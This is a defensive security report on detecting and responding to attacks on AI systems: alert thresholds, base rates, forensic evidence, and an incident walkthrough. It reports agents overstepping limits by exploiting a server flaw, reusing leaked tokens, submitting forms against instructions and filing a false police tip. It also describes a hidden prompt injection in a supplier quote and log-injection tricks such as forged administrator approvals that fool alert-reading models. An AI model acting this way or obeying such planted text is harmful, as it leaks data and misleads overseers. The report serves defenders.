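| Running commands through a software flaw | Hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and ran commands to finish its calculations | New processes on the university's server |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident | A completed form sent to an outside site |
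| Reaching restricted data | Took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map sends to browsers, then queried the map's server directly | Use of a token the company never issued to the agent |
| Getting around a tool's limits | Used free link-shortening services to get past a limit on the length of addresses | A connection to a known link shortener |

The rule about secrets and unknown addresses would not detect the map case, because the token went back to the site it came from. A gateway could detect it by keeping a list of the credentials each agent is supposed to use and alerting on any other.

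In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times by mistake, expecting another confirmation page. A monitor that read only the model's words could have found a sincere-sounding intention to stop, while the network log would have shown the submission. The six agencies want monitors to flag this kind of mismatch. However, alerts on every submitted form would produce many false alarms, because many websites send ordinary searches the same way. Blocking form submissions is simpler for agents that have no reason to fill in forms.

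The police tip came from the same model. Anthropic had it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip written as if from someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms, so a rule based on them would not have flagged the tip.

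According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the tip never reached the unit that vets information for investigators. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. The spam filter had limited the harm without anyone knowing that an AI was involved. The site had little other evidence of this, since the optional name and contact fields were blank, as they might be for any anonymous tip.

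### Searching the records afterwards

Both developers found these incidents by searching stored records, and such searches can also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test set-up had connected them to the real internet.

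Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases. The list of tests was incomplete. In August, while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff found another set with internet access, which included a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these and found the same four cases and no others as severe.

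The January case took about seven months to surface, and a firewall alert, a much simpler control, might have found it the same day. A test environment that is supposed to be offline should make no outgoing connections, so a single one in the firewall log is enough to trigger an alert. If the firewall covers every test machine, this rule doesn't depend on a model reading transcripts or on a list of which tests were online.

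Searching records afterwards is also expensive. In October OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models on around 7,000 GPUs, according to Information Age. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Few companies have that many records, but every company needs to keep its records long enough to search them. Defender XDR keeps data for 30 days by default, so the record of the Medicare breach could have expired more than three weeks before OpenAI documented it.

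## Setting thresholds and testing the detections

A highly accurate detector can still overwhelm a SOC with false alarms. Attacks make up a tiny share of what an AI system handles, so a small error rate on harmless activity produces far more alerts than the attacks do. Judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

### Why an accurate filter can swamp a SOC

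*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small site that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

Suppose an AI assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its prompt filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

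True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Precision: 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

At five minutes per alert, reading every alert would take about 840 hours a day, the work of 105 analysts. Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision, which would be only 1.0% even if the filter caught all 100 attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts and raise precision to 49%. As a rule of thumb, about half the alerts are real when the false positive rate equals the share of attacks in the traffic, which here is 1 in 10,000.

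In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) did the same calculation for two prompt injection filters they had trained. When one request in ten was an attack, the better filter had a precision of 89%. With the same threshold, its precision fell to 7% when one request in a thousand was an attack, and the other filter's fell from 81% to 4%.

The freight company's chatbot gets 5,000 requests a day. With the same share of attacks, the 1% filter would raise about 50 false alerts a day and one true alert every two days. One person could read a day's alerts in about four hours, but probably wouldn't keep it up for long. Axelsson cites studies of power station, paper mill and ship operators, which suggest that most have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

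A detection rule can produce useless alerts even when it works as intended. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a SOC that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, so a more accurate rule wouldn't remove them.

### How much a second signal helps

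The SOC can keep the 1% filter and raise an alert only when a second signal fires on the same request. Suppose this signal detects 80% of attacks, also has a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the filter's.

True alerts: 95 × 0.80 = 76

False alerts: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100

Precision: 76 / 176 = 43%

The SOC misses 19 attacks that the filter had caught but avoids nearly 9,900 false alerts. That is a good tradeoff for most teams, but the figures depend on the signals being independent, which they seldom are in practice.

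Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts that touch on security, such as a request for help writing chatbot instructions that resist hijacking. Their better filter flagged 38% of these, compared with about 1% of ordinary harmless text. A simple list of keywords and patterns flagged 23% of the security prompts, though it flagged almost nothing in the ordinary test set. A SOC that used the keyword list to confirm the filter's verdicts would therefore confirm many of its mistakes.

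| Share of the filter's false alerts that the second signal also flags | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 43% |
| 5% | 500 | 13% |
| 23% | 2,300 | 3% |

Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so the overlap in ordinary traffic is probably below 23%, but even a 5% overlap removes most of the gain. Overlap on the attacks can't make up for this because the second signal catches 80 of the 100 attacks, so at most 80 can set off both signals, compared with 76 if the signals are independent.

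Two signals are less likely to raise false alarms on the same request when they use different records, such as a filter that reads the request's text and a check that looks up an order's owner in the database. Their false alarms can still coincide. A hired security tester may type attack prompts from an unfamiliar network, and a product launch can bring new users, new addresses and odd questions at once. The SOC can measure the overlap on its own traffic. Two independent signals with 1% false positive rates should both fire on about 100 of every million harmless requests. If they both fire on 600, the second signal adds much less evidence than an independent one would.

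A platform can add up many weak signals instead of requiring two particular ones. Canale (2026) compared detection methods in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Rules that matched known bad patterns in single events found 73% of attacks, but with 4,640 false alerts a day. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, they found 1%. The best method combined alerts from better-tuned rules into a score for each person, machine or program, gave more weight to rules that seldom fire, and passed part of each score on to connected accounts and machines. It found 71% of attacks within a limit of ten false alerts a day.

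Those are best cases, because the simulator logs every layer and supplies every identifier needed to join the records. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the test attackers' activity within the limit only once.

### Which alerts should wake someone

The right threshold depends on how many alerts the team can read and how much harm a delay could do. A jailbreak attempt that the filter has already blocked can wait until the next working day. A stolen key can cost the company $1 million by morning, so even an alert that is usually wrong may be worth a phone call, as long as calls are rare enough that people still answer them.

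| Treatment | Alerts that suit it |
|---|---|
| Wake someone | Someone switches off content capture. A test environment that should be offline opens an outside connection. Requests per minute on a key far exceed its normal peak. |
| Read the same day | A key calls a model for the first time. A new account submits a job to the GPU cluster. |
| Group by user, key or agent | The filter flags a prompt. A tool refuses a request. An agent contacts an address for the first time. |
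| Store for hunting | The filter blocks a single prompt from a user with no other alerts. |

A single order lookup that returns another customer's data belongs in the same-day queue, since it may be a parent tracking a child's parcel, but five in ten minutes should page whoever is on call.

Grouping is often called risk-based alerting. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested it on eight sets of labelled alerts. They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, whether it recurred at regular intervals, how many other alerts the same machine or address had set off around that time, and how many different rules those alerts came from. The number of different rules was the most useful factor.

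In one set with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the combined score put 43 of the true alerts in the top 10% of the list, compared with an average of 28.6 when the list was sorted by severity. The top 10% still contains more than 900 alerts, and fewer than one in twenty of them are true. All the alerts came from ordinary machine and network sensors, and only one set included the everyday activity of a real company.

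The choice of grouping field matters a great deal for an AI system. Because visitors to the freight company's chatbot all share one key, the SOC should group by signed-in customer, or by source address for visitors who haven't signed in. For suspected model hijacking, grouping by key is better. For agents, the SOC should group by the parent agent's identity, so that a sub-agent's alerts count towards the parent's total.

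Grouping takes time because the score improves as later alerts arrive. With windows of up to an hour centred on each alert, analysts wait up to 30 minutes for the final ranking. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A rule meant to stop a fast theft therefore shouldn't wait for a group. An attacker can leave more than an hour between steps, so a SOC can also count different rules over a whole day. This worked nearly as well as counting over an hour (0.85 against 0.87), and a SOC can run both.

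Some teams let a language model close alerts that look harmless. In Canale's simulation, the model closed 90% of the false alerts it saw, but it also closed the alerts for 31% to 44% of the real attacks, and more when attackers wrote innocent explanations into fields they controlled. The risk is greater for alerts about AI systems because they often contain the attacker's own prompt. A fixed policy that sends the highest-risk alerts straight to a person limits the damage. With such a policy, the model closed the alerts for none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated runs, but for four attacks in three new runs.

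The usual way to quieten a noisy rule is to add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't fire. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of SIEM rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An attacker with no special permissions could make a program match 64% of the exclusions based on a file's path by giving it the right file name.

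The same mistake is easy to make with AI rules. If a token alert ignores requests whose client software calls itself "nightly-report", a thief can avoid the alert by using that name, because the caller sets that field. An exclusion based on the company's own network range is much harder to exploit. Each exclusion should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date.

### What to do when a model or application changes

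A new release can suddenly make a baseline wrong. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues raised the need for agreed "deviation thresholds" and said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

Take the key that normally uses 2.0 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 million and an alert at 3.6 million. The developers switch to a model that reasons for longer, and daily use rises to 4.0 million. The alert now fires every day for no good reason. If the SOC ignores it and lets a 30-day baseline adjust, after 15 days the baseline covers half old days and half new ones. Its average is 3.0 million, and its standard deviation is √(0.4² + 1.0²), or about 1.08 million, because the jump itself counts as variation. The alert moves to

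3.0 + 4 × 1.08 = 7.3 million tokens a day.

A thief could then use about 3.3 million tokens a day without triggering the alert, about twice the 1.6 million possible before the release. A release that reduces token use is worse in one respect, because the SOC gets no alert that the old limit is too loose. If normal use fell to 1.0 million, a thief could use 2.6 million a day until the baseline adjusted.

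Filters need new thresholds too. Shire and Kim trained the same filter five times from different random starting points. The best threshold for each copy ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the copies performed almost equally well. A threshold copied from one version to the next may therefore be badly wrong. A change in the application can also make a threshold unsuitable. When Shire and Kim reformatted harmless prompts about security, for example by wrapping them in the data format that tools return, their better filter flagged 81% of them.

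A practical routine for each release has four steps:

1. Before the release, run a fixed set of ordinary requests and recorded attacks through the old and new versions, several times each because outputs vary. Compare token counts, tools used and filter verdicts.
2. Give the new version to a small share of users, and keep the old baseline for everyone else.
3. Start a separate baseline for the new version. Until it has enough data, rely on fixed limits and on rules that need no baseline, such as the ownership check.
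4. Confirm that each rule still matches records from the new version, in case a field has changed its name.

Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. Where the provider allows it, the company can request an exact version. Otherwise, running the fixed set every day will often reveal a change.

### How to test whether the rules work

Many attacks appear in logs without triggering an alert. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports Picus's finding that, in the first half of 2026, companies' systems logged 58% of simulated attacks but raised an alert on only 14%. The simulations weren't about AI, and Picus benefits from bad results because it sells attack simulations, but the gap is a good reason to test the whole path from attack to alert.

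Staff can replay a recorded attack by feeding saved log records into the SIEM, which is quick but tests only the rule. Or they can repeat the attack against a test copy of the application, which also tests the sensors, the log collection and the correlation. For the freight company's chatbot, the test would use two invented customers, one of whom tries to get the other's order. Staff should record separately whether the model obeyed and whether an alert appeared, because the model may later obey an attack that it refused during the test.

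Each attack needs to be tested in several variants. In the Picus tests, security tools blocked one well-known password-stealing program 94% of the time when it read passwords from the usual place in memory, but 3% when it read them from the Windows registry. For Amazon Bedrock, the stolen-key test should be run through both `Converse` and `InvokeModel`. Keeping some attacks secret from the people who write the rules also helps. Canale's complete pipeline found about 60% of attacks overall, but only 17% of those whose types had not been used to tune it.

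Small tests give only weak evidence of a rule's error rates. A rule that misses 14% of a certain kind of attack has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. A set of 1,000 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, since it would produce about one false alert in the first case and usually none in the second. Running a new rule silently over last month's real records is a better test. The freight company handles about 150,000 requests a month, which would produce 15 false alerts at 0.01% and 150 at 0.1%.

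Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because they have almost no harmless use, but they catch only attackers who touch them. The team can leave an access key with no permissions in a settings file. The alert should fire when someone tries to use the key, not when the file is read, because a coding agent may read the file during ordinary work. The main source of false alarms is scanning software that tests the keys it finds. An invented order in the database works in a similar way, although a customer who mistypes an order number could reach it. A decoy document in the assistant's store can contain a unique phrase, with an alert if that phrase appears in traffic leaving the company. Retrieval alone should not raise the alert, because a broad question may retrieve the document innocently.

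In a red team exercise, people with permission to attack the company try to reach a goal, such as obtaining another customer's address, without warning the analysts. Afterwards both sides go through the timeline and mark, for each step, whether a system logged it, whether a rule fired and whether a person acted. A company can't test every possible wording of an attack. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. An in-house team should borrow published attacks like these and spend its own time on the company's data and tools.

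Rules also fail when their records stop arriving, so the SIEM should alert when a source sends none for longer than it ever normally does. If the chatbot receives at least 20 requests in its quietest hour, an hour without records almost certainly means a fault. The GPU cluster's scheduler may have nothing to log all weekend, so it needs to send regular dummy records. A harmless test prompt that should always set off the filter checks the whole path from the application to the SOC. If its alert doesn't appear within the hour, something on that path has broken.

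Finally, the team can map its rules to the techniques in MITRE ATLAS to find techniques with no rule. The map can make coverage look better than it is. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that the Sigma rules cover 329 techniques in ATT&CK, but that 84 of these are each covered by only one rule. Rule writers also assign the technique labels themselves, and nobody checks them. For example, one rule about failed access to a Windows service database is labelled as a different behaviour. Each entry on the map should therefore include the date when a test attack last triggered the rule.

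### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | Where to measure it | Mistake that flatters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of attacks that raise an alert | Replays and red team exercises, since nobody can count real attacks that went unnoticed | Counting attacks that a system only logged |
| Precision | Share of alerts that concern a real attack | Everyday alerts, without the tests | Counting alerts from the company's own exercises as true |
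| Time to detect | Time from the attacker's first action until a person recognises the attack | Exercises and real incidents | Leaving out attacks that staff found months later |
| Share of systems covered | Share of AI systems on the inventory whose records arrive and that have at least one tested rule | The inventory and the test dates | Counting systems whose logs no rule reads |

Suppose the freight company runs 40 test attacks in a quarter and 28 raise an alert, so the detection rate is 70%. If 6 of the quarter's 150 everyday alerts concern real attacks, precision is 4%. The chatbot and the cluster have tested rules but the coding agent doesn't, so coverage is two out of three systems, although the coding agent could do the most harm.

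A team can raise its detection rate by lowering every threshold, so the rate means little without the number of false alerts. Canale's measure combines the two by taking the share of attacks found within a fixed number of false alerts a day. The slowest detection times matter as much as the median, because the median can be 20 minutes even when one intrusion went undetected for two months.

### Independent evidence on commercial products

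As of early December 2026, no published independent test appears to measure how well commercial SIEM or XDR products detect attacks on AI systems. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked about commercial monitoring tools, "Has anyone assessed them?" Published tests of SIEM and XDR products cover ordinary intrusions, and the new tests of AI security cover other products.

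MITRE's evaluations are the best-known tests of endpoint and XDR products. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that the 2025 round imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-sponsored group Mustang Panda. Several vendors claimed 100% detection. MITRE gives no scores or rankings, as IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* points out, and it names the imitated group months ahead, so vendors can tune their products for the test. High detection rates also give little information about false alarms. Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026) reports that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 11 in 2025, and that Microsoft was among those that withdrew. For the 2026 round, Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC 2026* (2026) promises a unified scoring system and "no vendor-controlled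 results".

Two European testers do similar work. AV-Comparatives (2026) certified nine products in May after testing them against a 14-stage intrusion and checking how they behaved during harmless administrative work, but it names only the products that pass. Its September test, described in AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), used attack tools that testers had built with AI. That measures defence against attacks made with AI, not against attacks on a chatbot or an agent. In Britain, SE Labs plans to publish results from its new programme in January 2027. According to Poireault, the programme covers ransomware, malware, phishing and imitations of known attack groups.

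Two other organisations do plan to test defences against AI-specific attacks. In March, SecureIQLab (2026) published a test plan for products that sit between users, models and tools and block prompt injection, data theft and tool abuse. NSS Labs has a method for similar products that also covers the quality of their records. Good results would show that a product blocks attacks, but not that a SIEM turns the product's records into an alert that someone reads.

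The closest outside assessment of an XDR vendor's AI alerts is the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's ratings of Microsoft's, which include no test results. Canale's simulation includes the theft of model weights, but it used Canale's own versions of the detection methods rather than commercial products. Those methods missed thefts that showed up only as a large volume in a single log until Canale added a baseline for each account, table and hour, which caught 29 of 39.

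The remaining figures come from vendors. Reports by Sysdig, Google and CrowdStrike describe attacks that investigators reconstructed, which shows that the traces exist, but they don't give the number of attacks that the products missed. A buyer can fill part of this gap during a trial by testing the product on attacks the buyer has recorded, including some the vendor hasn't seen, and on a month of the buyer's harmless records. The vendor shouldn't be allowed to adjust the product between the two runs, since a product can catch every attack by flagging nearly everything.

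## Investigating an alert and containing the damage

Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that most security teams have plans for ransomware and stolen accounts, but very few have a documented response to a successful prompt injection against an assistant in daily use. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says such an incident can look like an ordinary data breach, though its trigger and evidence differ.

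### A supplier's quote

Suppose the freight company has added a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' quotes, compares them and drafts orders. The agent has its own identity and can read the purchasing team's shared drive and upload documents to suppliers' websites, but in the past 90 days it has opened files only in the quotes folder.

At 09:30 on a Tuesday, a tyre supplier emails a quote, which the mail system saves to that folder. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's email has hidden instructions in the quote, using white text on a white page. The instructions are for any AI system to collect the reader's current contracts and upload them to an outside address for "price verification". At 10:02 a buyer asks the agent to compare three tyre quotes, and four systems record what follows.

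| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Prompt filter | Possible injection in `quote-4471.pdf`, score 0.62, let through; trace `9c2e` |
| 10:02:18 | Identity system | Token `T-88` issued to `purchasing-agent` for the contracts folder, a first |
| 10:02:19 | Trace | `purchasing-agent` reads 14 contracts (9.6 MB), then calls `upload_file`; trace `9c2e`, token `T-88` |
| 10:02:47 | Network | Server `app-07` sends 3.1 MB to 198.51.100.23, which it has never contacted |

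The filter blocks only scores above 0.8, and ordinary quotes with ordering instructions often score around 0.6, so nobody would investigate based on the first record alone. The SIEM joins that record to the trace through the identifier `9c2e`, and joins the trace to the identity record through the token. The network record contains neither identifier, so the SIEM matches it by server name and time. This match is the least reliable because two other agents run on `app-07`. The XDR makes it more reliable by recording which process opened the connection.

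At 10:03:30 the joined records trigger a sequence rule, and the SOC receives one alert. The upload finished about 40 seconds earlier, so the response can only prevent further losses.

### What the analyst must establish

The on-call analyst opens the incident at 10:08 and first checks whether the model followed instructions in the document. The agent could have read the contracts for a legitimate reason, such as checking the quotes against current prices, so the analyst compares the buyer's request, the quote and the tool call. The upload address appears in the quote's hidden text and nowhere else in the conversation, which is strong evidence that the model followed the hidden instructions.

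Next, the analyst works out what data left. The agent read 9.6 MB and sent 3.1 MB, but compression can shrink text to a third of its size, so going by the network record alone, all 14 contracts could have left. The analyst then finds a 3.1 MB archive in the agent's temporary folder, which matches the amount sent and shows that only five contracts left. Two of them list drivers' names and mobile numbers.

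The analyst then searches the retrieval log for the quote's fingerprint and finds that two other AI systems had read it. An employee's document assistant summarised it at 09:55 and called no tools. An invoice-checking agent read it at 09:41. That agent can't upload files, but it saved a note in its long-term memory that this supplier needs copies of contracts "for verification". If the agent later gains an upload tool or passes the note to another agent, the attack could start again.

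In OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), an incident's "blast radius" also includes the business decisions that the AI system influenced. The purchasing agent recommended the tampered quote, so the buyer should hold the draft order and compare the three quotes by hand.

OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact and uses the highest score. The purchasing agent still works, which would score 1, but the loss of confidential contracts could score 4 and make the incident critical. OWASP's example targets for critical incidents are to start containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within 4 hours and restore service within 8 hours.

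### Containment choices and their costs

| Action | What it stops | Cost or weakness | Safe to automate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the outside address | More uploads to that address | The attacker can use another one | Yes, if the address isn't on the approved list |
| Revoke the agent's key or token | Anything that needs that credential | Stops every other program that shares it | Yes, if only this agent uses it |
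| Remove one tool | One route out, here `upload_file` | Buyers must upload by hand, and the agent may try another route | Yes, for tools that send data or money |
| Pause the agent | All its actions | Can leave tasks half done, such as an order sent but not entered in the accounts | Only if the business can wait |
| Quarantine the document | New reads of the file | Copies remain in mailboxes and search indexes | Yes, by moving the file without deleting it |
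| Clear the agent's memory | Planted instructions that would affect later tasks | Loses useful knowledge and evidence | No |
| Return to an earlier model or prompt version | Faults that a recent change introduced | Can bring back old faults | No |

At 10:03:31 the platform automatically blocks the address and removes the upload tool. Both steps are easy to reverse, and neither destroys evidence. At 10:12 the analyst pauses the agent without ending its process, copies its working data, and then revokes the token and quarantines the quote at 10:20. Rolling back to an earlier version would not help, because neither the model nor its prompt has changed. A rollback suits an agent that starts misbehaving just after an update.

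The invoice-checking agent needs more care. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, lists a memory reset among its general containment steps. Its sample procedure for attacks on memory, however, deletes or relabels only the malicious entries. Since one note is the problem here, the analyst saves a copy of the memory, deletes that note, and checks for later entries that repeat it.

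The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but requiring human approval for actions where an error would be serious, such as a system reset. Some vendors go further. Help Net Security's *Abstract links automated response actions directly to SIEM detection rules* describes a SIEM that can take containment actions as soon as a rule matches. The rule needs to be accurate, because if only 4% of its alerts are real, 24 of every 25 automatic actions will disrupt harmless work. That error rate is tolerable for blocking one unfamiliar address for ten minutes, but not for pausing the purchasing agent.

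Some of OWASP's examples need adapting. One rule quarantines an API key after more than 50 failed content checks from one network address in ten minutes. The freight company's customer chatbot uses one key for all visitors, so anyone could shut it down by sending 51 crude attacks. Blocking the visitor's session would be safer. Another rule kills a process when unusual processor use coincides with strange network traffic, but that would erase the evidence in the process's memory.

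The Coalition for Secure AI's sample procedure for prompt injection has a different weakness, which is that the response depends on where the instructions came from. For instructions in a retrieved document, the response is to filter the document and alert the SOC. If the company automated only that procedure, the purchasing agent would keep its token and its upload tool. The framework's general advice for agents, which includes disabling tools, fits this incident better.

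Someone must also have the authority to act at 10:12. In the framework's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer is responsible for doing it, and legal staff are consulted. A company with only one AI engineer should let the on-call analyst pause agents alone when that engineer is asleep.

### Evidence to save first

The two guides differ most on preserving evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including the model's weights and the state of the database used for document search. OWASP also tells staff to preserve logs, but for supply chain attacks it lists storing files and traces as work to do after the incident. In the same chapter, the containment steps for a model built in-house begin with removing the container.

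If the analyst removed the purchasing agent's container, the archive in its temporary folder would be deleted too, and the company might have to assume that all 14 contracts had leaked. But copying everything first could take hours, and the agent could send out more data in that time. A sensible order is to block the agent's outbound connections, pause it, copy the evidence, and only then take any step that destroys data.

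The most short-lived evidence comes first:

1. The paused process's memory and temporary files, including the text the model was working with.
2. The exact version of the quote, the passages in the search index and both agents' long-term memory, since anyone might change them.
3. The system prompt, model version and settings, with the raw prompts, responses, tool arguments and results.
4. Records from the mail, identity, network and file systems, before their retention periods end.

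Staff should fingerprint each copy and record who handled it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that courts may require verifiable forensic evidence, which goes beyond the documentation another engineer needs to reproduce an incident. The company should also keep the conversation out of future training data because it still contains the hidden instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking which user inputs enter training sets.

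### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If an analyst sends the same request and quote through the agent again, it may return an ordinary comparison of tyre prices. The two other systems that read the quote already behaved differently from the purchasing agent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists causes of such variation, including the model version, its settings, the random seed, the retrieved documents, the state of the tools and provider updates. An attacker can also blame a harmful action on the model's normal variation.

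*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compared repeated runs of the OpenClaw agent. Configuration files, stored credentials, folder layouts and patterns of file creation stayed the same, while the model's reasoning, its choice of tools and the notes it wrote to memory varied. Investigators can therefore expect to find the same kinds of files after each run, but they can't reconstruct the agent's decisions by running it again. The original record may also lack the agent's full reasoning, because during 2025 model providers increasingly encrypted it and showed customers only a summary.

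*NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes rerunning the agent from reconstructing the original run from sealed records. In one of its modes, software replaces the live model with the stored responses, so the reconstruction is the same every time. Investigators can use this to follow what happened at 10:02, but to see how the agent would respond to a changed prompt or a new safeguard, they need to rerun it live, with invented contracts and no internet connection.

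If the model obeys the hidden text 10% of the time, staff would need 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once. If they then change the prompt and see 50 harmless runs in a row, the model could still plausibly obey about 6% of the time.

The company therefore shouldn't rely on a better prompt. By 13:00 staff have removed the agent's access to the contracts folder and limited uploads to a list of suppliers' websites. They have also cleared the quote from mailboxes and search indexes. At 16:30, about six and a half hours after the alert, they restore the agent for two buyers under closer monitoring. This follows the Coalition for Secure AI's advice to restore service in phases.

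### What to ask the provider, and whom to tell

At 11:10 the analyst sends the model provider the identifiers of the agent's requests and asks it to preserve its records. The company should also ask:

- which exact model version answered, and whether it or its filters changed that day
- what verdicts the provider's own safety checks gave
- whether anyone used the agent's key from another network
- when the provider will delete its copies

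The provider may refuse, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists such refusals among the field's ongoing problems. The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and its infrastructure, and customers responsible for the application's prompts, filters and incident detection. Under that division, the freight company is responsible for most of this incident. It can expect more help from the provider if its contract already promises records and a response time.

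If the provider itself is compromised, OWASP advises the company to replace keys, suspend or limit use of the service, and demand a root-cause analysis, a list of fixes and a timetable for new controls. It also advises reassessing every output from the affected period, which could include months of drafted orders.

Inside the company, the analyst tells the incident commander and the lawyers at once, and the commander tells senior managers. OWASP suggests a second communication channel outside the company's systems, such as Signal. This is especially useful if a compromised agent can read company email, because the agent could read the response plan there.

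Staff should tell the five suppliers whose contracts leaked and the lawyers handling the drivers' personal data. They should phone the tyre supplier, since the attacker may still be reading its email. The Coalition for Secure AI points to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for breaches of personal data, to separate EU rules for critical infrastructure and finance, and to breach notification laws in all 50 US states. The lawyers should decide which laws apply and when each deadline starts, which is one reason to record when staff first knew that data had left. *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls the treatment of agents that operate across several jurisdictions an open question.

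### When a language model reads the alerts

If the SOC uses a language model to summarise the 10:03 alert, that model may read the same hidden text that misled the purchasing agent. Attackers can also reach the model without a document, by writing instructions into a web address, a browser name or a username in a failed sign-in, which the SIEM will record.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with logs they had generated. In each test, they added attack text to 120 malicious log entries and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. False claims that an administrator had approved the entry worked 68% of the time when the model had no protection, and 15% of the time when the prompt marked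 log fields as untrusted data.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict succeeded in 96% of cases without protection, and in 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. When the unprotected model failed, it usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called the entry harmless, so a check for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. Across all tasks and kinds of attack, the strongest protection cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. A newer model might do better or worse, so a SOC should test its own assistant. The Coalition for Secure AI encourages using AI to summarise evidence but warns that attackers can target such tools, and recommends measures such as running them in isolation.

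Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, accept that some attacks will succeed and limit what the AI assistant can do. It can propose six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run one of the platform's prepared scripts. The assistant names the action and its target, such as an address, but never writes the command. The platform checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then builds the command from a template and scans it before sending it to a machine. A separate filter, built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, uses a model to check the assistant's text inputs and outputs.

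They tested the filter on 200 attack texts placed in realistic log entries and 1,000 harmless log lines.

| Set-up | Attacks caught | Harmless lines flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.31 s |
| With the filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Small model first, filter only if it suspects an attack | 58.0% | 0.0% | 0.18 s |

The improvement is large, but 150 of the 200 texts came from public collections of harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. Only ten used a forged system message, the closest match to the false approvals that worked so well on GPT-4o mini. With a 14-second delay per alert, the SOC that received 24,000 alerts on its quietest days would need about four machines like the test computer running continuously on those days. The delay matters less for an action that waits for a person.

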